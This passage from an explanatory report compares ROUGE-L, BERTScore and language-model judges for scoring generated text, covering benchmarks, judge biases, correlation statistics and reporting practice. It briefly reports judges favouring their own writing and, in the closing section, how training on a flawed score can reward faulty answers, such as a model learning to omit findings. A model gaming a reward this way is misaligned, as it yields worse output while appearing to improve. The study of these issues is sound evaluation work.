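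BERTScore's correlation of 0.46 with these marks was second only to the 0.74 of JUDGEBERT, the researchers' own metric. But when the researchers put all the metrics on a scale of 0 to 10, BERTScore was above the students' average mark for 74 of the 90 test pairs (82%). Its typical error was 3.6 points, the largest of the eight metrics. Beauchemin and colleagues consider overestimates the more serious fault. A metric that is too strict only rejects some good simplifications, but one that is too generous accepts text that misstates someone's insurance cover.

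If these are raw scores, part of the overrating probably comes from BERTScore's high baseline, which could give even unrelated sentences 8 out of 10. The 82% is a good reason not to read a BERTScore as a mark out of 10, but it is weak evidence of how well BERTScore ranks clauses.

The students also disagreed a lot. Two students gave the same pair the same mark only 26% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.10. Two of the five were consistently stricter than the others. If alpha measured the reliability of a single student's marks, even a perfect metric could reach a correlation of only about 0.60 with the average of all five. JUDGEBERT reached 0.74, so the alpha was probably calculated as if marks were unrelated categories, with 7 against 8 counting as the same disagreement as 1 against 10. If so, the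 average marks are more reliable than the alpha suggests.

Beauchemin and colleagues chose only metrics built on neural language models, so the study does not compare ROUGE-L with the students' judgments. The students also saw each passage without the rest of the contract. An exclusion in one clause can depend on a definition several pages away, so a metric that works on single clauses may miss an error in a complete contract.

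### Related-work sections in scientific papers

*RWGBench* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 systems on writing the related-work sections of 100 computer science papers. A related-work section explains how a paper fits in with earlier research. The references are the original sections, which average 687 words. *RWGBench* scored each text with ROUGE-L, with BERTScore using the scientific encoder SciBERT, and with GPT-5.5 as a judge of coherence, organization, fluency and style. It also measured how many of the papers cited in the original section each system cited.

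Twenty of the systems did not search for literature. Sixteen received the papers the authors had cited, and four wrote the section without a list of papers. The table shows some of these systems.

| Writer | Share of the authors' citations found | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no papers supplied | 0 | 0.173 | 0.639 | 0.490 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no papers supplied | 0 | 0.169 | 0.641 | 0.540 |
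| GPT-5.5, no papers supplied | 0 | 0.127 | 0.573 | 0.720 |
| GPT-5.5, given the cited papers | 0.97 | 0.134 | 0.587 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-V3, given the cited papers | 0.77 | 0.127 | 0.575 | 0.270 |
| The paper's authors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.525 |

Among these 20 systems, ROUGE-L and BERTScore rank the texts in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88. Correlation with the model judge is only 0.20 for ROUGE-L and 0.30 for BERTScore, and with 20 systems neither is distinguishable from zero. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the five GPT-5.5 systems. The judge gave them the five highest marks, but they got below-average ROUGE-L scores. Without them, the correlations with the judge rise to 0.79 for ROUGE-L and 0.76 for BERTScore.

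GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the writers, so it may have favored its own prose. It may also write well but word things differently from the authors, which would lower its similarity scores. Xie and colleagues had Claude and Gemini score a sample of the texts. Among pairs in which both judges had a preference, Claude agreed with GPT-5.5 on 95% and Gemini on 93%, so favoritism is less likely to explain most of the gap.

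ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the model judge all fail to detect the most serious fault in a related-work section, a lack of traceable citations. Among the 20 systems, the highest ROUGE-L and BERTScores went to texts in which the researchers could not match any citation to a paper. The judge also gave its highest mark to such a text, but it had been instructed to ignore whether the citations were right.

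All 20 ROUGE-L scores lie between 0.115 and 0.173, around the rough estimate of 0.16 for unrelated long texts. SciBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so unless the researchers split the texts, BERTScore compared little more than half of a typical section.

Six graduate students compared pairs of sections in a separate, blind test. The model judge agreed with the students' majority on writing quality in 11 of 17 clear cases, and in all five cases where the students were nearly unanimous. The researchers report similar checks for some of their citation measures, but not for ROUGE-L or BERTScore. The benchmark therefore shows that the scores disagree with the model judge, but not whether the students would have agreed with the scores or the judge.

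ROUGE-L and BERTScore also rank systems differently from a model judge on some tasks in *AcademicEval* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which models write titles, abstracts, introductions and related-work sections for recent papers. Systems that first retrieve relevant passages often had the best ROUGE-L and BERTScores. The judge, which assessed qualities such as novelty, consistency and factual accuracy, also preferred these systems for related-work sections, but not always for titles and abstracts.

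### Expert checklists instead of similarity

Ruan and colleagues use a checklist of required content instead of a similarity score. Their benchmark, ExpertLongBench, has 11 tasks in nine fields, including law, medicine, chemistry and finance, and experts wrote or approved the checklist for each task. Two of the tasks involve whole legal documents. The checklist has 26 items for summaries of court cases, whose references average 1,778 tokens, and 41 for statements of fact, which average 5,155 tokens.

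The researchers give several reasons for this approach. Methods that split a text into separate facts ignore which facts matter for a particular task. Model judges often use vague criteria such as "helpful", and checklists written by models miss requirements that only a specialist would know. A lawyer reading a case summary, for example, needs the cause of action, the law the claim rests on and the remedy the plaintiff wants.

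A language model extracts the candidate's information on each checklist item, and another model has already done the same for the reference. GPT-4o then checks for each item whether the reference contains the candidate's information and whether the candidate contains the reference's. *Checklist precision* is the share of items that pass the first check, and *checklist recall* is the share that pass the second.

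An invented example shows the difference from ROUGE-L. The reference is "The plaintiff alleged sex discrimination under Title VII and sought damages and an injunction." The candidate is "The plaintiff alleged sex discrimination under Title IX and sought damages."

| Item | Is the candidate's information in the reference? | Is the reference's information in the candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of action | Yes | Yes |
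| Legal basis | No | No |
| Remedy | Yes | No |

Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/3 and F is 0.44. ROUGE-L is 0.80 because ten of the candidate's eleven words match. Title VII covers employment and Title IX covers education, so the one word that doesn't match changes which law applies.

In ExpertLongBench, the 11 models tested wrote something about more than 67% of the required items, but what they wrote was often wrong, so the best model's average F score was only 26.8 out of 100. Such text probably shares much of its vocabulary with the reference, which would raise its scores on ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

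Checklists do not measure anything outside the list, including clarity and organization, and they take time to write. Experts spent more than ten hours on the one for case summaries. The method also depends on models to extract and compare the information. Ruan and colleagues found that the extracted references were more than 90% faithful and complete on two tasks, and that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely on the comparisons. But agreement between two models does not show that experts would reach the same verdicts, and smaller judges agreed least with GPT-4o on the two legal tasks.

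In a more direct check, radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions one by one on 60 studies. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted, but agreed with only 75 of its 100 verdicts that an error was clinically significant. Splitting the reports into findings did not make the metric much better at ranking them. When Corbière and colleagues just asked the same language model how many significant errors a report contained, its answers had a correlation of 0.81 with radiologists on ReXVal, compared with 0.79 for the full method. On the CT reports, asking directly did slightly worse for significant errors (0.42 against 0.45) but better for all errors (0.66 against 0.53). The main advantage of the full method is that a radiologist can look up each counted error and overrule it.

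## When a model judge disagrees with the scores, which is right?

A model judge is more likely to be right than ROUGE-L when it can check a short answer against the correct one. On documents of thousands of words, judges agree with experts only slightly more often than chance, so a disagreement does not show whether the judge or the score is wrong. Both can also be right, because they sometimes measure different things.

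### How a model judge works

A model judge reads a prompt and writes a reply, and a program extracts the verdict from that reply. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides the prompt into two parts, an instruction and one or more candidates. The instruction states the task that the candidates respond to and the form the verdict should take. It can also include a reference or a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria.

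A model judge can rate one text, choose between two, or rank several. Ratings are easy to average, but many texts get the same rating. Choosing between two texts forces the judge to prefer one, but the choice can depend on which text comes first in the prompt.

A reference helps a model judge check facts it hasn't learned. But the judge then depends on the reference, as ROUGE-L and BERTScore do, so an outdated reference can lead it to reject a correct candidate.

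A judge and a score can disagree for three reasons. The score may be wrong, for example because a correct answer uses different words from the reference. The judge may be wrong, for example because it overlooks that a long, polished answer misses the question. Or the two may measure different properties, such as closeness to the reference and how well the answer follows instructions. In that case, more evidence about accuracy won't settle the disagreement, and someone has to decide which property matters.

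### Short answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong

A study of *hallucination detectors* shows how much can depend on the choice between a score and a judge. These programs try to spot answers that a language model has made up by giving each answer a number that should be higher when the answer is wrong. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and they commonly label an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L score against the correct answer is below 0.3.

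*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) relabeled the same answers using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and labeled the model's answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". The answers came from two small language models and three sets of factual questions. The table shows the probability that a detector gives a wrong answer a higher number than a correct one, averaged over the three sets. Guessing would give 0.5.

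| Detector | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral-7B, judge labels | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L labels | Llama-3.1-8B, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Eigenscore (how much the model's internal states vary between repeated answers) | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
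| Length of the answer | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |

The largest drop the paper highlights is for perplexity with Mistral on one set of questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a fall of 45.9%, but that is the difference divided by the lower number. Relative to the original 0.852, the fall is 31%. With Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy hardly changed.

The last row of the table explains most of the gap. With ROUGE-L labels, counting the words in an answer detected "wrong" answers better than any detector in the table, because ROUGE-L penalizes length. When the reference is a single word, a correct six-word answer scores at most 0.29 and is labeled "wrong". In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is "1813" and the model wrote a 12-word sentence ending with that year, which scores 0.15. ROUGE-L can also pass a wrong answer, as when "23 episodes" scores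 0.5 against "24 episodes".

Mistral often ignored the instruction to answer briefly. On questions taken from Google searches, ROUGE-L labeled 7.8% of its answers correct and the judge 39.0%. Llama wrote shorter answers when the prompt included five examples, and the two methods then labeled nearly the same share correct, 28.1% and 29.2%.

Janiak and colleagues checked the judge against people on 200 of Mistral's answers, and deliberately included many on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. Three volunteers marked each answer. The published results fit a sample of 70 wrong answers and 130 correct ones:

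| Method | Wrong answers labeled wrong | Correct answers labeled wrong | Agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 | 0.14 |

The judge was clearly better, although it rejected almost one in five correct answers. Both methods would probably make fewer errors on a random sample, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree.

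Part of the problem is the fixed threshold of 0.3, not ROUGE-L itself. Measured against the judge's labels, the probability that ROUGE-L scored a correct answer above a wrong one was 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for BERTScore. ROUGE-L therefore ranked the answers fairly well, but applying the threshold discarded much of that ranking information.

### Story pages that BERTScore and the judges rank differently

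*What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces Omni-StoryBench, which tests how systems continue a children's book by producing the next page's text, picture and speech. The test has 900 pages and 32 system configurations. The researchers scored the text with BERTScore against the real next page. Three open-weight language models also rated it from 1 to 10 on four criteria: whether it fits the book's description, continues the story, follows the instructions for the page, and agrees in meaning with the real page.

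Across the 32 configurations, the Pearson correlation between BERTScore and the judges' average rating was 0.54, and the Spearman correlation was 0.70. On a ten-point scale, BERTScore ranged from 8.0 to 9.1 and the judges' ratings from 3.3 to 9.4.

BERTScore's range is narrower than the judges' mostly because the scores were not rescaled against a baseline. If the researchers used the package's default English encoder, which has a baseline of about 0.83, rescaling would stretch BERTScore's range to between −1.7 and 4.6, as wide as the judges' range.

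The difference in ranking is real. The table shows some of the models that wrote the text.

| Model | Average length in characters | BERTScore | Judges' rating (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 245 | 0.882 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 226 | 0.882 | 9.4 |
| Dynin-Omni | 143 | 0.908 | 6.2 |
| MMaDA | 131 | 0.873 | 4.5 |
| AnyGPT | 381 | 0.802 | 3.3 |
| The real pages | 107 | – | – |

Dynin-Omni had the highest BERTScore, but the judges rated Claude and GPT-5.4 more than three points higher. MMaDA's BERTScore was only 0.009 below Claude's, even though the judges gave MMaDA less than half of Claude's rating.

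The correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. The 32 configurations use only 13 different models to write the text, because many differ only in how they produce pictures or speech. When each model counts once, the Pearson correlation is still 0.54, but much of that comes from AnyGPT, the worst model on both measures. Without it, the correlation drops to about 0.23.

Hyeon and colleagues suggest that the large models write too much for a children's book. Their texts are more than twice as long as the real pages, and the judges accept the extra detail, but it adds little to BERTScore. Across all the texts, longer ones tended to have lower BERTScores (a correlation of −0.39) and slightly higher ratings (0.10). The correlation with ratings is too weak to explain the whole difference, and AnyGPT's texts were the longest in the table but had the lowest rating.

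Human ratings support the judges, within limits. Twenty-four annotators rated outputs from all 32 configurations on ten story pages, and their text ratings had a system-level Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the judges' ratings. But the annotators used the same four criteria as the judges, none of which directly covers whether a text is short enough for a young child. The study also did not compare BERTScore with the annotators' ratings. The judges are the better guide for choosing a system that follows instructions, but if the goal is text that resembles a real picture book, BERTScore may measure something the judges' criteria leave out.

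### How often judges match experts on long documents

Most tests of model judges use short texts. Chen and colleagues list seven earlier collections whose average candidate length is below 450 tokens. Their own collection, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 items with an average candidate length of about 9,250 tokens, and experts supplied the correct verdicts.

The researchers tested eight judges, counting Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode as two. Each judged the texts under up to four conditions: with only the basic instruction, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts matched the experts', averaged over all eight.

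| Task | Average length in tokens | Basic instruction | With a rubric | With a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer of a long analysis correct? | 3,053 | 55% | 55% | 82% |
| Research reports in Chinese, plain text | 18,013 | 55% | 71% | 63% |
| Research reports in Chinese and English, original layout | 10,131 | 42% | 48% | 42% |
| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | 56% | 56% | 58% |
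| Medical reviews | 4,764 | 52% | 48% | 50% |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | 58% | 58% | – |

Across all 32 combinations of judge and condition, agreement with the experts averaged 56%. The best, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67%. Choosing at random between two texts would match the experts about half the time, or less if the experts also declared ties. Some figures are below 50% because a judge that gives two reports the same rating counts as wrong unless the experts also rated them equally.

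References helped most when the judge only had to compare a final answer with the correct one. That task accounts for about three quarters of the average gain from adding a reference. On it, GPT-4o-mini was right 80% of the time with a reference and 40% without one. A reference did little for reports and surveys, whose quality is harder to judge by comparison with a second document. These results fit the hallucination study, where GPT-4o-mini was the judge and also had a short correct answer to check against.

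A more capable model was not always a better judge. With only the basic instruction, GPT-5.2 averaged 46%, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B averaged 55%. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode lowered its average over all conditions from 58% to 53%. Accuracy fell with length on three of the six datasets, but not on the other three.

Two examples show how model judges overrate long reports. In one, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly general software instructions, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while people scored it 5.87. In the other, a user asked about Anthropic's Streamable HTTP, and the report mainly described a different streaming feature. The judge treated the two as the same and scored the report 8.85, while people scored it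 5.37.

LongJudgeBench shows that model judges are unreliable on long documents, but it does not test ROUGE-L or BERTScore, so it does not show that those scores are more reliable. It also does not test GPT-6 or Claude 5 models as judges, and these may be more reliable than the ones it does test.

### Order, length and spelling

Some of the judges' errors follow patterns unrelated to quality. Chen and colleagues showed judges each pair of texts twice, with the order reversed, and counted how often a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times, and therefore a different text each time.

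| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on almost four in five pairs of creative texts, although it was a fairly good judge of short factual answers. So a judge's performance on one kind of text is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

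Jahan and colleagues ran similar tests on long answers with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Reversing the order of the answers changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points. This suggests that order has little effect on overall accuracy, but a judge can give different verdicts on many pairs and still get the same number right.

When the model judges disagreed with the human preference, GPT-4o had chosen the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases (59%) and Gemini in 248 of 432 (57%), while Llama had chosen it about half the time. Most of the human preferences are forum votes, so some of these disagreements may be the voters' errors rather than the judges'.

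Another test measured how often each judge gave circular preferences, preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that the three answers can't be ranked. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama and 15.3% for Gemini.

Finally, the researchers altered the answers in ways that should not change which one is better. They picked the words that most influenced a smaller model and replaced them with synonyms or misspelled them. Synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6%, and misspellings lowered it by 10.7%, from 69% to about 62%. Some readers would also mark down an answer full of typing errors, so not all of that drop is a flaw in the judge. ROUGE-L has the same weakness to a greater degree, since a misspelled word no longer matches at all.

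### What newer checks of judges found

A model judge can agree with people on nearly every response and still detect no errors. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) used a model judge to check whether responses by newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were faithful descriptions. The judge labeled all 105 responses faithful, so it matched the researchers' own labels on 102 and missed all three that they considered inaccurate. Cohen's kappa for this result is 0, because a program that always prints "faithful" would do equally well. As models improve and their errors become rarer, a high agreement rate becomes weaker evidence that the judge can detect those errors.

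A badly worded rubric can also make a judge disagree with experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared the ratings of two judges, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5, with the median expert ratings of 320 short summaries. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Criterion | Gemma-3 | Qwen-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
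| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 |

Both judges disagreed with the experts on fluency more than expected by chance. The rubric asked for text without formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lowercase, so the judges may have penalized the lowercase while the experts ignored it. Crowdworkers' fluency ratings also had negative agreement with the experts, so the disagreement may partly come from how people understand the criterion.

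Researchers often compare a model judge with one label combined from several people's ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested judges on code summaries and descriptions of code changes, and found that this comparison often makes a judge appear to match or beat people when the raters disagree. The combined label is less noisy than any one person's rating, so this result does not show that the judge is a better rater.

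### The case for each side

The main argument for a model judge is that it does not need the candidate to share the reference's wording. It can accept "high blood pressure" for "hypertension" and a different order of sections, and it can detect a missing "not" that barely changes either score. It can also work without a reference and follow instructions about what readers need. On answers to open questions, the GPT-4 judge that Xian and colleagues tested tracked human ratings far better than ROUGE-L or BERTScore did.

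One argument against model judges is that they can be inconsistent. Their verdicts depend on the prompt and the order of the texts. They may also change from run to run even with randomness turned off, so Jahan and colleagues asked each question three times and took the majority verdict. In the story test, pairs of different judge models using the same criteria differed by an average of 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 10 on the same text. A consistent judge can still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with human raters. It also cites evidence that judges favor their own writing, a bias that later work linked to how familiar a text is to the judge.

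ROUGE-L and BERTScore take little compute and give the same result each time. Neither scores a particular model's style higher unless it resembles the reference, and anyone can trace a ROUGE-L score to the words that matched. But repeating the calculation never reveals a wrong dose or a reversed conclusion.

The answer usually depends on whether the judge has something specific to check. If it does, and the score is low because the candidate is longer than the reference or uses different words, the judge is probably right. If the judge was only given a general instruction to assess a long report, its verdict deserves much less confidence. In Laban and colleagues' editing tests, when the documents had similar lengths, a GPT 5.4 judge was only slightly closer than ROUGE-L to the purpose-built programs.

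### Settling a disagreement

The most direct way to find out whether the judge or the score is right is to read the texts on which they differ most. A BERTScore of 0.88 and a rating of 7 are on different scales, so the first step is to rank all the texts by each method and compare the ranks. The texts chosen for reading should include some that the judge ranks much higher than the score does and some that it ranks much lower, because reading only one group would show only one kind of error.

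An expert then rates these texts without seeing either result or knowing which system wrote them. Someone who has seen a judge's 9 out of 10, with a fluent justification, may look for reasons to agree. The expert should write down the reason for each rating, because it shows which of the three explanations applies. In the invented example below, a team ranks 40 medical reports by ROUGE-L and by a model judge, and an expert rates four of them.

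| Report | Rank by ROUGE-L | Rank by judge | Expert's rating (of 10) | Expert's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 3 | 9 | Correct and complete, but in a different order from the reference |
| B | 4 | 33 | 2 | Nearly identical to the reference, but with ten times the right dose |
| C | 31 | 2 | 3 | Well written, but does not answer the question |
| D | 5 | 30 | 7 | Accurate, but ignores the requested layout |

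ROUGE-L is wrong about reports A and B, and the judge is wrong about C. The judge penalized report D for its layout and ROUGE-L did not, so the team has to decide whether layout matters to its readers.

Four texts can reveal a type of error but not how common it is. If an expert reviews 20 disagreements and sides with the judge in 15, that is reasonable evidence for preferring the judge on texts of this kind, since chance alone would favor the judge at least that strongly only about 2% of the time. The expert should also read some texts that both methods rank highly, mixed in with the others, because a fault that both methods miss won't show up as a disagreement. The team needs to repeat the check if it changes the judge's prompt or model.

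## How can you check whether a score works for your own documents?

A team can check a score by having experts rate a sample of its documents and comparing the ratings with the score. This takes more documents than many teams expect, because a correlation from 50 texts is very imprecise. The team can also put known errors into good documents and see whether the score falls. This takes less work and may be enough to rule a score out.

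### Choosing and rating the sample

The sample should match the subject, length and language of the documents the team will score later. Several systems should write a document for each task, so that the team can compare texts on the same task as well as system averages. Older models and different prompts can serve as extra systems.

Including weak texts usually makes a score look more reliable. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) compared two collections of rated news summaries. One contained summaries chosen to cover high and low automatic scores, and the other contained summaries chosen at random. Automatic scores generally correlated better with human ratings in the first. A team should therefore calculate the correlation twice, once for all texts and once for only those good enough to be real contenders.

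At least two experts should rate each text without knowing which system wrote it. They should give separate marks for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and organization, because an automatic score may agree with their marks on one quality but not the others. At 15 minutes per text, two experts need a combined 100 hours to rate 200 texts.

Whether the experts see the reference also matters. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that automatic scores generally agreed better with people who judged summaries against a reference, and could correlate negatively with ratings given without one. Showing the reference makes sense for measuring how much of its content a text covers, but experts should rate quality without it.

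The team should then compare the experts' ratings with each other, since disagreement among the experts limits how well any score can match them. It can also show each expert a few texts twice to check their consistency. In Lin's *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, a 2004 study of ROUGE, judges who saw the same summary more than once gave it the same rating about 82% of the time for single-article summaries and 92% for multi-article ones. If the experts barely agree, they need clearer instructions before the team calculates anything else.

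### How precise is the correlation?

The team needs a document-level correlation to know whether the score can pick the best of several drafts, and a system-level one to know whether it can pick the best system. Each should come with a confidence interval. The standard method converts the correlation r from n texts to another scale, adds and subtracts a margin, and converts the results back:

z = arctanh(r), margin = 1.96 / √(n − 3)

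Suppose a team has one text for each of 50 tasks and finds a Pearson correlation of 0.40. Fisher's z is then 0.424, with a 95% margin of 0.286, which gives an interval from 0.138 to 0.710. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.61, so the score could be nearly useless or fairly good. Adding texts narrows the interval slowly.

| Texts | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.40 |
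|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.28 to 0.51 |
| 400 | 0.31 to 0.48 |

The formula assumes independent texts and normally distributed values. If five systems each write on the same ten tasks, the fifty texts are not independent, so the true uncertainty may be larger. For such data, Deutsch and colleagues recommend *bootstrapping*, in which a program draws systems and documents at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

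The method was tested by calculating confidence intervals on half of the data and checking whether they contained the correlation found in the other half. At the system level, 95% intervals that varied both systems and documents contained that correlation in 82% to 98% of trials, depending on the collection. Intervals that varied only the documents contained it in 58% to 70%, which suggests that the choice of systems causes more of the uncertainty. Adding systems may therefore help more than adding documents when the goal is to rank systems.

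Even large collections can leave wide confidence intervals around system-level correlations. With 16 systems and 100 news articles, the interval for the Kendall correlation of ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 could therefore be putting 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order.

### Comparing two scores on the same texts

Suppose a rival score has a correlation of 0.50 with the expert marks on the same 50 texts. Its interval, 0.26 to 0.68, overlaps most of the first score's interval. From this overlap alone, the team can't tell whether the rival is better or the two are equally good. Both correlations use the same expert marks, so one odd mark can raise or lower both. A *paired test* accounts for this by testing the difference between the correlations.

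The result depends on how strongly the two scores correlate with each other. If that correlation is 0.95, a standard paired test gives a probability of about 1.5% that chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.10, because near-identical scores make nearly the same errors. If the correlation is 0.5, the probability is about 43%, and the team would need about 290 texts for the same gap to be statistically significant.

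Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test for comparing how well two summary scores correlate with human judgments. The test puts both scores on the same scale, swaps each text's two scores with a probability of one half, and recalculates the gap between the correlations. After thousands of repetitions, the share of random gaps at least as large as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce such a gap. In a simulation, this test detected a deliberately weakened version of ROUGE more often than the alternatives. Williams' test, which is common in translation research, almost never detected it.

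### How many documents and references are enough?

Lin estimated how many documents are needed to show that ROUGE has any system-level correlation with judges. The estimates used samples of different sizes from the 2001 Document Understanding Conference data and allowed for uncertainty. The study covered ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-SU4 (which counts single words and pairs of words with short gaps), but not ROUGE-L.

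| Task | Score | Documents needed, one reference | Documents needed, three references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of one article | ROUGE-1 | 86 | 71 |
| Summaries of one article | ROUGE-SU4 | 86 | 66 |
| Summaries of several articles | ROUGE-1 | 10 | 9 |
| Summaries of several articles | ROUGE-SU4 | 18 | 13 |

When a summary covers several articles, each set of articles on one topic counts as one "document." These numbers are minimums, enough only to show that the correlation is above zero. Lin concluded that the number of documents matters more than the number of references for comparing systems, but that judging individual summaries would take several references.

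In *References Matter*, a later study, ROUGE needed 5 to 10 references per news article to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore did with one, when each summary kept its highest score across the references. Averaging the scores worked better, and with more than three references, averaged ROUGE-L ranked systems more consistently than BERTScore. Extra references also improved agreement with human ratings of individual summaries by older systems, but not of summaries by large language models. A team that scores current models may therefore gain more by rating more documents than by writing more references.

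### Testing deliberate errors

*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) proposed testing scores with edits whose effect on quality is known. A score should fall when an edit damages the quality it is meant to measure, but not when the edit is harmless. The table shows how five edits affect the ROUGE-L score of a 3,000-word text that starts out identical to its reference.

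| Edit | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Delete a section that makes up a quarter of the text | 0.857 |
| Change one number | 0.9997 |
| Reverse the main finding by deleting "not" | 0.9998 |
| Replace every fifth word with a synonym | 0.800 |
| Move the second half in front of the first | about 0.5 |

The two harmless edits lower the score the most (assuming the order of the halves doesn't matter), and the reversed finding lowers it the least. A real candidate would start from a lower score, so a team should make these edits to its own good candidates and compare the drops. If an error lowers the score by less than a typical rewording does, the score cannot reliably detect that error in texts by different writers.

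Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026), in *CTest-Metric*, tested scores in three ways on chest CT reports. When a language model reworded the reports without changing their clinical meaning, the general text scores, including ROUGE and BERTScore, fell by 1% to 49%. When the researchers inserted several errors into a reference report, BERTScore fell by only 0.02, while GREEN, a metric that counts clinical errors, fell by 0.61. Clinicians also rated the 175 reports on which the metrics disagreed most. GREEN had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with their ratings, compared with 0.26 to 0.35 for the general text scores. Randomly chosen reports might have given different correlations, but all three tests suggest that the general text scores are unreliable for these reports.

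People need to check the edits, especially if a language model makes them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes an audit of 40 errors inserted into scientific papers, of which only 33 were clearly errors. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) reduced this problem for answers about meetings by making the model cite the transcript passage that contradicted each error and having a program confirm that the passage existed. A team should also report each type of error separately, because the evaluator in that paper's tests detected 55 of 58 reversed claims but only 44 of 56 changed numbers.

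The size of a drop matters as well as its direction. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) lengthened summaries without adding information and expected a good score to stay the same. ROUGE-L and BERTScore both fell as the summaries got longer, with a Spearman correlation of −1 between the amount of lengthening and the score. But the correlation would also be −1 if the score fell by only a thousandth at each step, so it doesn't show whether the drop was large enough to matter.

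Another of their results suggests a fault in the test. They rebuilt summaries one sentence at a time, and ROUGE-L fell as the summaries became more complete. If the finished summary was also the reference, as their description implies, ROUGE-L could only have risen, because the first n words of an m-word reference score 2n/(m + n), which increases with n. Running a test first on a case with a known answer would catch such problems.

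### What to report with a score

Many papers leave out details that readers need to interpret a score. According to *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), researchers named the software library for only 34.2% of the metrics in papers at one conference and 42.6% at another. Packages have different defaults, which can change the score. In *CiteBench* (2022), switching ROUGE packages raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points, mainly because one package stemmed words by default. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) could reproduce only one published result to within 0.5 ROUGE points.

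A report should state:

- the package, its version, and any options such as stemming
- whether ROUGE-L used one longest common subsequence for the whole text or one for each sentence, and whether the result is recall or an F-score
- how the program split the text into words and sentences
- the encoder and layer for BERTScore, and whether the scores use idf weighting or baseline rescaling
- what the program did with texts over the encoder's input limit, and how many texts this affected
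- the number of references per document, and whether the program kept the highest score or the average

BERTScore's software prints a code that covers only part of this list. The code in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) also records rescaling and the fast tokenizer, but not the number of references or what happened to long texts, so researchers have to add those themselves.

### Using a score as a training reward

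Developers can also train a model to raise its score. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each one a score called a *reward*, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely.

A score that misses some errors is riskier as a training reward than as a check. Suppose 2% of answers have a fault that makes them score higher than any answer without it. The highest-scoring of 50 random answers will then have the fault about 64% of the time. Training on the score makes the fault more common, so the average score rises while the answers get worse. In tests by Schwartz and colleagues, BERTScore usually rated an empty radiology report higher than a model's actual report, so training on it could teach a model to leave findings out.

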